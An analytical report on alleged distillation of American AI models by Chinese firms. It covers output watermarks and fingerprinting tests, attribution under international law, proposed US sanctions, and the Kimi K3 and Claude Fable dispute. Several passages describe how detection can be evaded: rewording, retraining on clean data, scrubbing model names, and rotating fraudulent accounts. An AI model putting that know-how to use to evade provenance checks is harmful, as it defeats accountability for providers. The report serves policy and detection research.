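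*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. Ideally, the original model confidently gives the same wrong answer to a question whatever the order of the options, and unrelated models seldom choose that answer. Two models can easily share right answers, but a shared set of unusual mistakes suggests common descent. The method selects 40 questions for each original model from 3,000 in a standard knowledge test. In one example, a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with the original on 39 of the 40, while a separately trained Qwen model agreed on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. Across 770 pairs of models, the method identified 87.8% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%.

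Zhang and colleagues also ran the method of Nikolić and colleagues on their own pairs. It caught only 19.4% at the same false positive rate, though it had done much better in its own evaluation. The main reason seems to be that the testers questioned many of the suspects in a chat format but the original model without one, which changed the wording of the answers. When both models received plain text, the gap between the methods narrowed considerably.

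Both methods assume that the suspect's developer does not try to avoid detection, but someone who has stolen a model has every reason to try. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could retrain a model to change its answers to the public questions they use, and they advise against using their scores as the sole basis for an accusation.

A company can prepare for theft by putting a mark in its model's weights. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained models to watermark their answers only in one domain, such as French text. The owner can later send a suspicious service 1,000 questions in French and check the answers for the mark. The mark survived ordinary retraining, compression and five deliberate attempts to remove or block it. The owner must still be able to query the suspect model, which is not possible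 if a thief runs it offline.

The table compares the methods. In the last column, "caught" refers to the true positive rate.

| Method | What it tests | Mark placed in advance? | Attempts to evade it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation fingerprinting (Xu and colleagues) | Training on outputs | Yes, in the text | Mixing in unmarked answers weakens it | 55% caught, no false alarms in 100 |
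| Decoy keys (Chang and colleagues) | Training on outputs | Yes, in the text | Further training on clean data mostly defeats it | 79% or 45% caught at 0.1% false positives |
| Shadow models (Chen and Du) | Training on outputs | No, but needs the provider's logs | Rewording weakens it | All caught at the 0.02 level |
| Output similarity (Nikolić and colleagues) | Copied and adapted weights | No | Assumes none | 80–90% caught, 90–95% of flags correct |
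| Stemma (Zhang and colleagues) | Shared descent | No | Assumes none | 87.8% caught at 1% false positives |
| Marked domain (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Copied and adapted weights | Yes, in the weights | Survived five attempts | All caught |

### Names and habits of speech

Public accusations often rest on cruder evidence, such as a Chinese chatbot replying that it is Claude or ChatGPT when a user asks who made it. An opinion article in China-US Focus treated a Kimi model from Moonshot AI as a clone partly because users could trick it into referring to itself the way its American rival does. The later dispute over Kimi K3 included both Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark about watermarks and the model's references to itself as Claude.

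A chatbot predicts its own name as it predicts any other text, based on the developer's training, the operator's instructions and the conversations in the training data. If many of those conversations include an assistant that introduces itself as Claude, a model not firmly trained on its own name may do the same. The developer could have collected Claude's answers on a large scale, or people could have posted many such conversations online. The name therefore suggests that some of Claude's text, or text about Claude, reached the training data, but not how much or by what route. The absence of the name is even less informative, because a developer can delete a rival's name from its data with a simple search.

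A similar style is even weaker evidence of a particular teacher, because AI models share many habits. Anthropic's explanation of its watermark mentions two, frequent use of the word "quietly" and of the sentence pattern "this isn't X, it's Y". Such habits can suggest that an AI model wrote a text, but not which one. Style becomes useful evidence when a tester measures it against suitable comparison models, as Chen and Du do with their shadow models.

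### Innocent routes to the same result

Even a correct finding that a model learned from a rival's outputs can lead to a false accusation of theft, because the outputs can reach a developer in several ways. The web contains a growing amount of AI-written text, and a developer that collects web pages for training will collect some of it. Some people publish AI-written solutions as training data. One such public collection, OpenR1-Math-220k, pairs mathematical problems with a reasoning model's worked solutions, and Chang and colleagues took the problems for their experiments from it. A developer may also unknowingly buy saved copies of Claude's answers from a reseller.

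Distillation can also happen indirectly, through an intermediate model. The teacher in several of these experiments was a model that DeepSeek made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of its own R1. A developer who trains a new model on that teacher's answers gives it some of R1's traits without sending DeepSeek any questions. If R1 had been trained on an American model's outputs, a faint trace of that model might be passed on as well.

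A model trained on web pages that include a little of Claude's text would probably not trigger the watermark test used by Chang and colleagues, who could not detect the watermark when it was in a tenth or less of the training answers. However, they used small, specialised training sets and did not examine a model trained on billions of web pages. Tests without a watermark are more vulnerable to contamination, because shared data makes two models more alike and the tester has no secret key to distinguish copying from training on the same data.

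### From a test result to a probability

The probability that a particular developer distilled a particular model depends on how likely that was before the test as well as on the test result, so a p-value alone does not give that probability. Bayes' theorem combines the two. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose an accuser thinks, based on its logs and other evidence, that there is a 30% chance a developer deliberately distilled its model. It then runs a test with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.02, and the result is positive. Of 1,000 developers in the same position, 300 would have distilled the model, and the test would flag 270 of them. It would also flag 14 of the 700 who had not. The probability that a flagged developer deliberately distilled the model is therefore 270 out of 284, or about 95%.

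Now suppose that all the developers trained on web data full of the accuser's outputs, and that this raises the false positive rate to 0.3. The test still flags the 270 guilty developers, but it also flags 210 innocent ones. The probability of guilt falls to 270 out of 480, or 0.56, even though the suspect's test result is the same as before.

This second rate is the one that matters in a real dispute, but nobody has measured it for leading commercial models. Researchers would need a group of such models that they knew had not been trained on the accuser's outputs, and developers seldom disclose enough about their data to confirm this. The published false positive rates come from experiments in which the researchers controlled every student model's training data, or from public models with documented histories.

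The starting probability matters as well. If the accuser had no logs and tested a developer only because its new model was surprisingly good, 5% might be more reasonable. A positive result would then give 0.70 at the low false positive rate, but only 0.14 at the high rate.

A test that misses many guilty developers can still be strong evidence when it flags one. Chang and colleagues reached a true positive rate of 0.45 and a false positive rate of 0.001 with the harder watermark. At those rates, a positive result would raise the 30% starting figure to above 99%, while a negative result would lower it only to 19%. An accused company could cite a negative result in its favour but could not claim that the test had cleared it.

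Accusers also usually look at more than one suspect. If a provider tested ten innocent laboratories at a false positive rate of 0.02, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 18%, and the public would probably hear only about the laboratory that was flagged. A stricter threshold of 0.002 for each laboratory would reduce that chance to about 2%. The shadow-model method would need 499 independent shadow models to reach that threshold, and for a commercial-sized suspect, each would cost far more to train than the small ones in the experiment.

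### What a positive result leaves open

A positive test for training on outputs shows that the accuser's text, or text descended from it, affected the suspect's training, but not how the developer got the text. Anthropic says that its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation, so the mark looks the same whether Claude's answers came from fraudulent accounts, a data seller or a public website. A provider could narrow down the source by marking only the answers it sends to suspicious accounts, as Xu and colleagues propose. If that mark later appeared in a laboratory's model, the text would very likely have passed through those accounts, although the laboratory might have got it from a reseller.

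The test also cannot show who ordered the collection, because the finished model would carry the same trace whether an engineer acted on their own initiative or a manager or ministry gave the order.

A p-value measures how confident the tester can be that some influence exists, not how much the distillation helped. The tester can increase that confidence by asking more questions. With the formula that Xu and colleagues use, a suspect that chooses green tokens 51% of the time has a p-value of about 0.14 after 10,000 passages and about two in a billion after 100,000, even though the model and whatever it gained from the teacher are the same in both cases.

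## From a company to a state: responsibility and the law

Query logs and provenance tests seldom show whether a state was behind an alleged theft, which is the question that matters most in a dispute between governments. For the legal rules on this question, lawyers usually start from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat their rules for attributing acts to states as customary law, which binds states because they follow it as a legal obligation.

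Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct counts as its own and breaches an obligation it owes under international law. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), written by European and Chinese lawyers, distinguishes legal attribution, which decides whether conduct counts as a state's own, from technically tracing an operation and from a government's political decision to blame someone, neither of which can establish a wrongful act.

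### When a company's act counts as the state's

States are not normally responsible for what private people and companies do. The articles make several exceptions, four of which could matter in a dispute over AI models.

Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, armed forces and intelligence services. If a Chinese intelligence officer copied a model's weights in his official capacity, China would be responsible even if he had disobeyed orders. The leading precedent is the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers shot a French national after failing to extort money from him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted under cover of their status as officers.

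Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a contractor that runs a prison. Training a language model does not involve exercising governmental authority, so this article would seldom apply to an AI developer.

Most of the argument would concern Article 8, under which a private party's conduct is the state's if the party acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough. But according to the International Law Commission's commentary, the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and the conduct in question must have been an integral part of it.

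The International Court of Justice set the standard of control in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed and supported the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. For the United States to be responsible for the contras' abuses, Nicaragua would have had to prove that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred, and heavy subsidies and general dependence were not enough to prove this.

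The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test, "overall control", in the Tadić case. That test still required the state to help plan and supervise military operations as well as pay for them. Funding alone would therefore not make a Chinese ministry responsible for an AI laboratory's distillation under either test.

State ownership alone doesn't settle whether a company's act counts as the state's. When a state-owned Iranian oil company seized an American firm's property, a claims tribunal declined to treat the seizure as Iran's act, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, where the state had used its control of a company to achieve a particular result, the tribunal did treat the company's acts as the state's.

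Article 11 covers conduct that a state adopts afterwards. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the court held that this made the militants' acts Iran's own. Verbal approval alone is not enough. A Chinese minister who praised a laboratory's new model would not be adopting the laboratory's method of obtaining its training data, and a government that denies anything was taken has not adopted the conduct.

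### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes the campaigns as conducted "likely with Chinese government awareness" and later "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". The table distinguishes knowledge from other roles a government might play.

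| Government's role | What it might look like | Is the distillation the state's act? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Officials learn that a laboratory is harvesting Claude's answers | No |
| Tolerance | Officials could stop the laboratory and choose not to | No, though their inaction could breach a separate duty |
| Encouragement | Officials urge laboratories to catch up with American models and reward those that do | No, unless the encouragement amounts to instructions |
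| Direction | A ministry tells a laboratory to harvest Claude's answers | Yes, under Article 8 |

Both of the agencies' phrases describe the case in the first row. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reads the wording as "awareness, not direction", and notes that it is cautious compared with the detail on which models each company targeted.

The word "likely" weakens the claim further. In American intelligence analysts' standard vocabulary, it means a probability of 55 to 80%. If the agencies used it in that sense, they allowed for at least a 20% chance that the Chinese government did not know.

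The phrase also does not specify when the government knew. Anthropic publicly named three of the six companies in February, so any official who read the news knew of the allegation by September. Such knowledge is relevant to the government's role only if officials had it while the companies were collecting the data, in campaigns that the agencies date back to late 2024.

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop private conduct it knows about. In the Tehran case, the court found Iran at fault for failing to protect the embassy in the period before its leaders endorsed the occupation, because states owe one another a duty to protect embassies. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the court held more broadly that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. An American lawyer could argue that China had to stop the campaigns once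 it knew about them. But governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace, and it would apply only if distillation violated the rights of the United States as a state, not just Anthropic's rights under its terms of service.

### How close the companies are to the state

Americans who want a tougher response point to the companies' military ties. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute that documented dozens of contracts in which China's military bought systems built on DeepSeek's models. It also cites US officials who say DeepSeek has willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, on the Entity List for advancing China's military modernisation through AI. Other companies'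 work can also reach the military through China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages the armed forces to use civilian technology.

This evidence shows that the Chinese military benefits from what the companies build, but not who decided to collect Claude's answers. An American cloud company's contracts with the Pentagon do not make its business decisions acts of the US government, and the same reasoning applies to DeepSeek. Critics can add that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence services, so officials could order a company to collect the answers. That makes state direction more plausible, but under Article 8 the state must have actually given instructions or exercised control.

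China rejects the allegations, and Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, called them a deliberate attack on the country's development in AI. The companies' structure gives China some support on the narrower question of the state's role. Alibaba has shareholders around the world, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and both have an obvious commercial reason to want cheap training data even without a government order. The failure of the espionage charges against Ding, which concerned one engineer and two start-ups, has little bearing on what officials may have told a large laboratory.

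A secret order would leave few public traces, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that the Chinese state did not direct the distillation. But it means that anyone who claims the state did so is relying on intelligence that others cannot check, or on a guess based on the companies' general ties to the government.

### Whether the taking is unlawful

Even if a state directed the taking of a model, it may not have broken international law. No general rule prohibits espionage as such, though a spying operation can still be unlawful because of how it is carried out, for example if the spies damage the computers they enter. Governments disagree about whether merely breaking into a computer in another country violates that country's sovereignty. In 2015 the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer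 to benefit its companies. That was a political promise, not a treaty, and a government that knew about a theft but did not support it would not have broken the promise.

Unauthorised distillation is even harder to fit under an international rule, because the distiller usually obtains answers that the provider's servers were built to provide. Its legality depends mainly on national law, where four legal theories are available.

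Breach of contract is the simplest legal claim. Toner notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged that the activity they had detected breached their terms of service because its purpose was to train competing models. But a contract binds only those who accepted it, and that may be a reseller rather than the laboratory. A breach also gives the provider a private claim for compensation, which an American company would struggle to collect in China.

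Trade-secret law might apply where distillation lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data, which Toner thinks could count as acquiring a secret by improper means. A provider would struggle to call an answer secret after selling it to a customer, but would have a better case if the distiller had tricked the model into revealing reasoning that the provider normally hides. No one has settled whether answers collected in bulk qualify as trade secrets, so *The Case for Imposing Costs* advises against starting with the trade-secret sanctions law that the State Department used against Ding's start-up, whose case involved confidential files.

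American law also makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. *The Case for Imposing Costs* considers this a more direct fit, since the operators used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the offence to exclude people who misuse information they were entitled to access. Prosecutors would have to rely on the false identities and the evasion of blocks, not on what the users did with the answers. They would also struggle to bring anyone from China to trial.

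Copyright is the weakest of the four. American copyright law protects works by human authors, and a chatbot's answer may not have a human author. Providers' terms also commonly give the customer whatever rights exist in the answers.

Theft of weights raises fewer doubts. An intruder who copies them breaks computer-misuse law, and an employee who does so steals a trade secret.

### Sanctions without proof of state direction

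Since courts offer slow and uncertain remedies, *The Case for Imposing Costs* proposes that the US government sanction the companies directly, in three phases:

1. The Commerce Department adds DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to the Entity List and presumes that it will refuse export licences, with an exception for dialogue on AI safety.
2. The president declares a national emergency over the taking of American AI capabilities. The government then bars American cloud companies from selling the listed firms computing power for training, and freezes the assets of individuals and proxy operators involved in the campaigns.
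3. If the companies continue, the government freezes their own assets and threatens foreign cloud providers that serve them with the same treatment.

In each phase, the government would state what the companies must do to have the measures lifted. Officials do not have to show that the Chinese state was involved. To put a company on the Entity List, they need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against American security or foreign-policy interests.

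The proposal has practical weaknesses, and *The Case for Imposing Costs* acknowledges several of them. Chinese companies have used foreign data centres and set up new subsidiaries within weeks of a listing. China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, which the United States cannot easily replace.

Critics also accuse the American laboratories of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on web pages and books without permission. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". The proposal replies that the Chinese campaigns differ because they used fraudulent accounts, and that copyright holders can sue American companies in American courts. It also bases the case for sanctions on the risk that China's military will use the extracted capabilities, a risk that exists whether or not the laboratories did anything wrong. This answers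 the charge of hypocrisy well, but the case then depends on how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models, which nobody outside the companies has measured.

Congress is considering a similar approach in H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced in April, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks". The department would publish their names, a committee of officials would vote on adding later offenders to the Entity List, and the president could freeze any offender's assets.

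The bill defines an attack broadly, as extracting a model's capabilities to train another model by evading access controls, using false credentials or simply breaching terms that forbid such training. Because any foreign attacker would count as an "entity of concern", a French start-up that trained a model on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms could qualify. Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, coordination and focus, and from their timing relative to another model's development. Anthropic relied on these signs in February, but a company testing a competitor's product can produce several of them.

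The bill's assessment would have to identify any Chinese or Russian government agencies that had given the attackers "material assistance". Under Article 8, such assistance is closer to the support the United States gave the contras than to effective control, so a finding of assistance would not make the distillation China's act.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but objects that terms of service are private contracts, which vary between companies and change often. She would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also warns that the public list would probably rest on companies' disclosures instead of independently verified evidence, and wants the government to publish a summary of its reasons for listing each name.

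The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) lists the vote as 43 to 0. In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Huizenga, tried to add it to a larger bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It had evidently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

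A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. It would have the government's standards institute write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). A provider could follow the guidance without proving who was behind the queries, so misidentifying the culprit would do much less harm.

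### Countermeasures and the price of a mistake

A government that believes another state has wronged it can respond in two ways. It can do something unfriendly but lawful, such as cancelling a visit or refusing to sell chips. Lawyers call this retorsion, and it requires no proof of wrongdoing. Most export controls fall into this category, although trade agreements may limit them. The government can also take a countermeasure, an act that would normally be unlawful but is permitted because it responds to another state's wrongful act. Suppose American military hackers broke into a Chinese laboratory's servers and deleted a model they believed was derived from stolen weights. If that violated China's sovereignty, the United States could defend it only as a countermeasure.

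The commission's articles allow the injured state to act only against the state responsible, and only to make that state comply with its obligations. The injured state must normally demand compliance first, give notice and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate to the injury, must not involve force, and should be reversible as far as possible. Deleting the only copy of a model would probably fail that last condition.

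If China had not directed the theft, or if the theft broke no international obligation, the American operation would itself be a wrongful act. In the commission's view, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, and an honest error is no defence. The United States would have to stop the operation and make full reparation by restoring what it had destroyed, paying compensation or, where neither was possible, acknowledging the breach or apologising.

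A government could make this mistake more easily when there are more uncertain steps between the evidence and the conclusion that a state is responsible. The following figures are only illustrative. Suppose an official is 95% sure that someone used an American model's answers to train a particular Chinese model. If that is true, the official sees an 80% chance that the named company did it by forbidden means, since the company might have bought the data innocently. If the company did do it by forbidden means, the official sees a 30% chance that the Chinese state directed it. The chance that all of this is true is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 23%.

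The official can thus be 76% sure that the company is guilty, which might justify putting it on the Entity List, and still face a 77% chance that a countermeasure would punish a state that had not directed the theft. Better logs would help little, because even complete certainty about the company would raise the overall probability of state direction only from 23% to 30%. Evidence that doubled the chance that a guilty company was acting under state direction would raise the overall probability to 46%.

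The same calculation shows why it matters whether a government knew about a campaign or directed it. If the official thought it 70% likely that the government knew what the guilty company was doing, the chance of a distillation campaign with state knowledge would be 53%. If a politician then said that the government did it, rather than that it knew, the claim would go from slightly more likely than not to probably false.

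States have not agreed on how much evidence they need before they act. One government, in a position collected by CCDCOE, a cyber-defence centre in Estonia that works with NATO, holds that the difficulty of tracing cyber operations must not become a reason to require less evidence. If the standard is high, some states will escape responsibility for what they did. *Cyber attribution* (Tsagourias and Farrell, 2020) calls these cases responsibility gaps and discusses proposals to close them, including an international attribution agency.

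Other scholars have focused on what accusers should publish. The law professor Kristen Eichensehr argues that international law should require a government that publicly blames another state for a cyberattack to disclose enough evidence for others to check the claim. Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis argue that accusations can help create new customary law over time, which gives governments a reason to say which rule they think the accused has broken. In the September advisory, the breach the agencies allege is of American companies' terms of use. H.R. 8283 as introduced would fall short of Eichensehr's standard because officials could not publish a provider's confidential information without its permission. A company might be put on the public list with no way to examine the logs used as evidence against it.

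## A disputed accusation in detail: Kimi K3 and Claude Fable

In July 2026 a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable, but published none of the evidence that Eichensehr thinks governments should disclose. Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model, and Moonshot ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027.

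### What the officials said and showed

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X on 22 July that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026) also quotes his claim that Moonshot had built a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models and switching between several means of access to avoid detection. In the same post, according to Quartz, Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American rules bar from sale to Chinese companies, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

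Kratsios published no evidence for these claims, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. When Anthropic accused Moonshot in February, it had at least given a count of exchanges and listed the kinds of evidence it held. The most informative detail in Kratsios's accusation is the internal platform, because a provider's logs show the requests that arrive but not the software that sent them. Officials may have learned of the platform from a source inside Moonshot, which would be strong evidence, or inferred it from how traffic moved between accounts, which would be much weaker.

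The chip allegation does not support the distillation allegation. If anything, it offers a rival explanation for K3's quality, since a company with a large supply of the best American chips would need Fable's answers less.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made a broader claim on Fox Business the day before. Officials, he said, were "finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese models, a remark that MeriTalk quotes in full. He named no company and gave no technical evidence, according to *Bessent Warns Chinese AI Firms Could Face US Sanctions Over IP Theft*. A true watermark would be better evidence than anything Kratsios offered. It would settle whether Fable's text had reached K3 only if all of the following were true:

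- An American provider was already marking its text when the Chinese developers collected it. Anthropic announced Claude's watermark only in August, so Bessent would have to mean an unannounced mark or another company's.
- The provider had fixed its secret key before it tested the Chinese models.
- Models with no connection to a distillation campaign did not carry the mark. Finding it in many Chinese models at once could mean that many companies distilled, or that they all trained on the same public data.
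- K3 was one of the marked models, and the mark came from Fable and not from an older Claude or another company's model.

Even then, officials would not know who had collected the text or how much it had helped. Bessent may also have used the word "watermark" loosely. PetaPixel's *The US is Concerned Over ‘IP Theft’ by Chinese AI Labs* (2026) compared his remark to AI reproducing Getty Images' visible watermark. K3 had been calling itself Claude that week, and a non-specialist might well call that a watermark.

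### Whether Fable's answers could have reached K3 in time

The most popular reply to Kratsios was that Moonshot had not had enough time. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who joked, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the AI company Snorkel, argued that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks.

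Both men counted from 1 July, but Anthropic first launched Fable on 9 June. On 12 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems*, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic switched it off worldwide because it could not practically enforce a rule based on nationality. Fable returned on 1 July. Anyone who collected its answers in June had almost five weeks to use them before K3 came out.

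Three days would have been long enough to collect a useful number of exchanges with Fable. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, a rate that would have produced nearly two million in the June window. Lambert estimates that the main use of distillation takes up to about a million good answers. Moonshot, which had raised $2 billion in May, could also have afforded them. At Fable's price of $50 per million output tokens, a million answers averaging 10,000 tokens would cost about $500,000. These figures show only that a campaign was feasible, since nobody has published a count of Fable exchanges linked to Moonshot.

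Fable's answers reached someone working with Moonshot before K3's release. Moonshot AI reports Fable's scores on several tests, including its own coding benchmark, in the footnotes to its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). It says that on one public test Fable "hit fallbacks" in 35% of tasks, meaning that Anthropic's safeguards passed the work to a weaker model. A third party ran Fable for at least one of the comparisons. A few hundred benchmark runs are far too few for a distillation campaign, but they show that Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese companies had not kept Fable out of reach. Anthropic built Fable on a more powerful model, Mythos 5, which was available only to selected organisations. Officials did not allege that Moonshot had obtained Mythos 5.

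Whether Moonshot could have used such answers depends on the stage of training. A developer first trains a model on a vast body of text, which takes months for a model of K3's size. K3's training text reportedly ends in early 2026, before Fable existed, so Fable cannot have contributed to this stage. The later refinement of the model is a different matter. According to Diogenes / Oratis, in *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on Moonshot's technical report, the company refined K3 in three steps:

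1. It trained the model to imitate good answers.
2. It used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialist versions, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort.
3. It trained a single model on the nine specialists' outputs, which is itself a form of distillation, with Moonshot's own models as the teachers.

Training on answers from another company's model fits most naturally into the first of these steps. If Moonshot had added Fable's answers there in mid-June, it would have had to finish the reinforcement learning and the merger within about a month. Moonshot has not published a schedule, so outsiders cannot say whether that was possible. Moonshot could more easily have used Fable to grade answers during reinforcement learning, or added a short round of imitation near the end. Fine-tuning itself can be quick, as Muennighoff's team showed on a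 far smaller model. If Moonshot had collected the answers in July, it would have had time for little more than minor final training, because it also had to test the model before release.

The timing argument therefore rules out the version of the accusation in which Moonshot built K3 by copying Fable, but not Kratsios's literal claim that Moonshot distilled Fable while developing K3.

The short interval could even count against Moonshot. Text from an older Claude model could have entered K3 innocently, through web pages collected for the first stage of training. If the reported cutoff is right, those pages were collected too early to include text from Fable. A clear trace of Fable in K3 would then mean that someone had added the text during refinement, after 9 June. Moonshot would find it hard to blame the open web, though it could still say that it had bought the text from a data seller.

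### Moonshot's explanation of K3's strength

Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation. According to DW (2026), it told the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily* that the gains came from original improvements to the model's architecture.

*Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report the company released with the weights on 27 July, describes those improvements. Most language models compare each new token with every earlier one, so the work quadruples when the text doubles. Three-quarters of K3's attention layers instead use Kimi Delta Attention, which updates a fixed-size memory as the model reads. A second method, Attention Residuals, lets later layers draw selectively on the output of earlier ones. K3 also has 896 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", and uses only 16 of them for each token. Moonshot estimates that these changes, together with better "training and data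 recipes", let it get about 2.5 times as much from its computing power as it did with its previous generation, Kimi K2.

The architectural part of this account is credible. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot had already published both methods, and Kimi Delta Attention appeared in an experimental model in 2025. Moonshot could not have learned either method by questioning Fable, whose answers do not reveal how Anthropic built it. But the architecture determines how efficiently a model learns, and distillation would have supplied some of the material it learned from. Moonshot has published very little about that material. NVIDIA, which hosts K3 for developers, lists the size of K3's training data and how Moonshot collected and labelled it as undisclosed.

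Outsiders who examined K3 mostly agreed that distillation could explain only a small part of its strength. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, is "clearly part of the story" but clearly nowhere near the whole of it. He points out that K3 falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, on a preliminary, unofficial version of Epoch AI's index of general capability. On that measure, there is no sudden jump that distillation from Fable would be needed to explain. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain away K3's performance, even though his employer competes with Moonshot.

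Lambert made a different objection. He argued that if companies could catch up by imitating a stronger model's answers, they could already have matched K3 or the GLM models from the Chinese company Z.AI by training on those models' outputs, and none has. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the testing company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the belief that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 had just topped Arena's web-development ranking, ahead of Fable. A model trained on another model's answers can overtake it in one skill, especially after reinforcement learning, but not through imitation alone.

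Two observations give some support to the accusation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that K3 was about eight months behind the leading models after its basic training, which would mean that later training narrowed the gap. Mowshowitz attributes some of that narrowing to distillation, though good reinforcement learning would produce the same pattern. K3 is also oddly weak at hacking for a model so good at programming, and American and British government testers found it significantly worse at hacking than other leading models. Fable's safeguards block or divert many security questions, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about hacking from them. But security researchers see a similar weakness in other open-weight models, so it is weak evidence that Fable was the source.

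### A model that called itself Claude

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, offered more direct evidence. He said in an interview with the council's president that K3 often identified itself as Claude and used language significantly similar to Fable's (Froman and McGuire, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, 2026).

Researchers at MATS, an AI safety training programme, had tested the first of these claims the day after K3's release. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that they asked K3 who it was ten times, with no other instructions, and it answered Kimi six times and Claude four times. With so small a sample, the true rate of Claude answers could lie anywhere between about 17% and 69%. When the team repeated the test on 20 July, K3 did not call itself Claude once in 40 attempts, which suggests that Moonshot had changed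 something in the service. Later tests that found no Claude answers would therefore not be evidence about how Moonshot trained K3.

Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model that predates Fable by months, had the same habit. *Some models don't identify with their official name* surveyed 102 models and found that 38 claimed at least once to be a different model. K2.5 did so in 39% of its replies. Moonshot may have trained both K2.5 and K3 on Claude's answers, as Anthropic's February accusation would suggest, but because K2.5 is older than Fable, the shared habit is not evidence that K3 was trained on Fable. The survey also found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another.

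Deleting another model's name from the training data may not stop a model from identifying as that other model. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers trained open models on 1,000 everyday questions answered by a GPT or Claude model, after removing every answer that named a model or company. The retrained models still often began to identify as GPT or Claude. Some readers thought a careful distiller would have deleted such an obvious clue as the name, but K3's habit is compatible with deliberate distillation followed by an attempt to hide it, as well as with accidental contamination.

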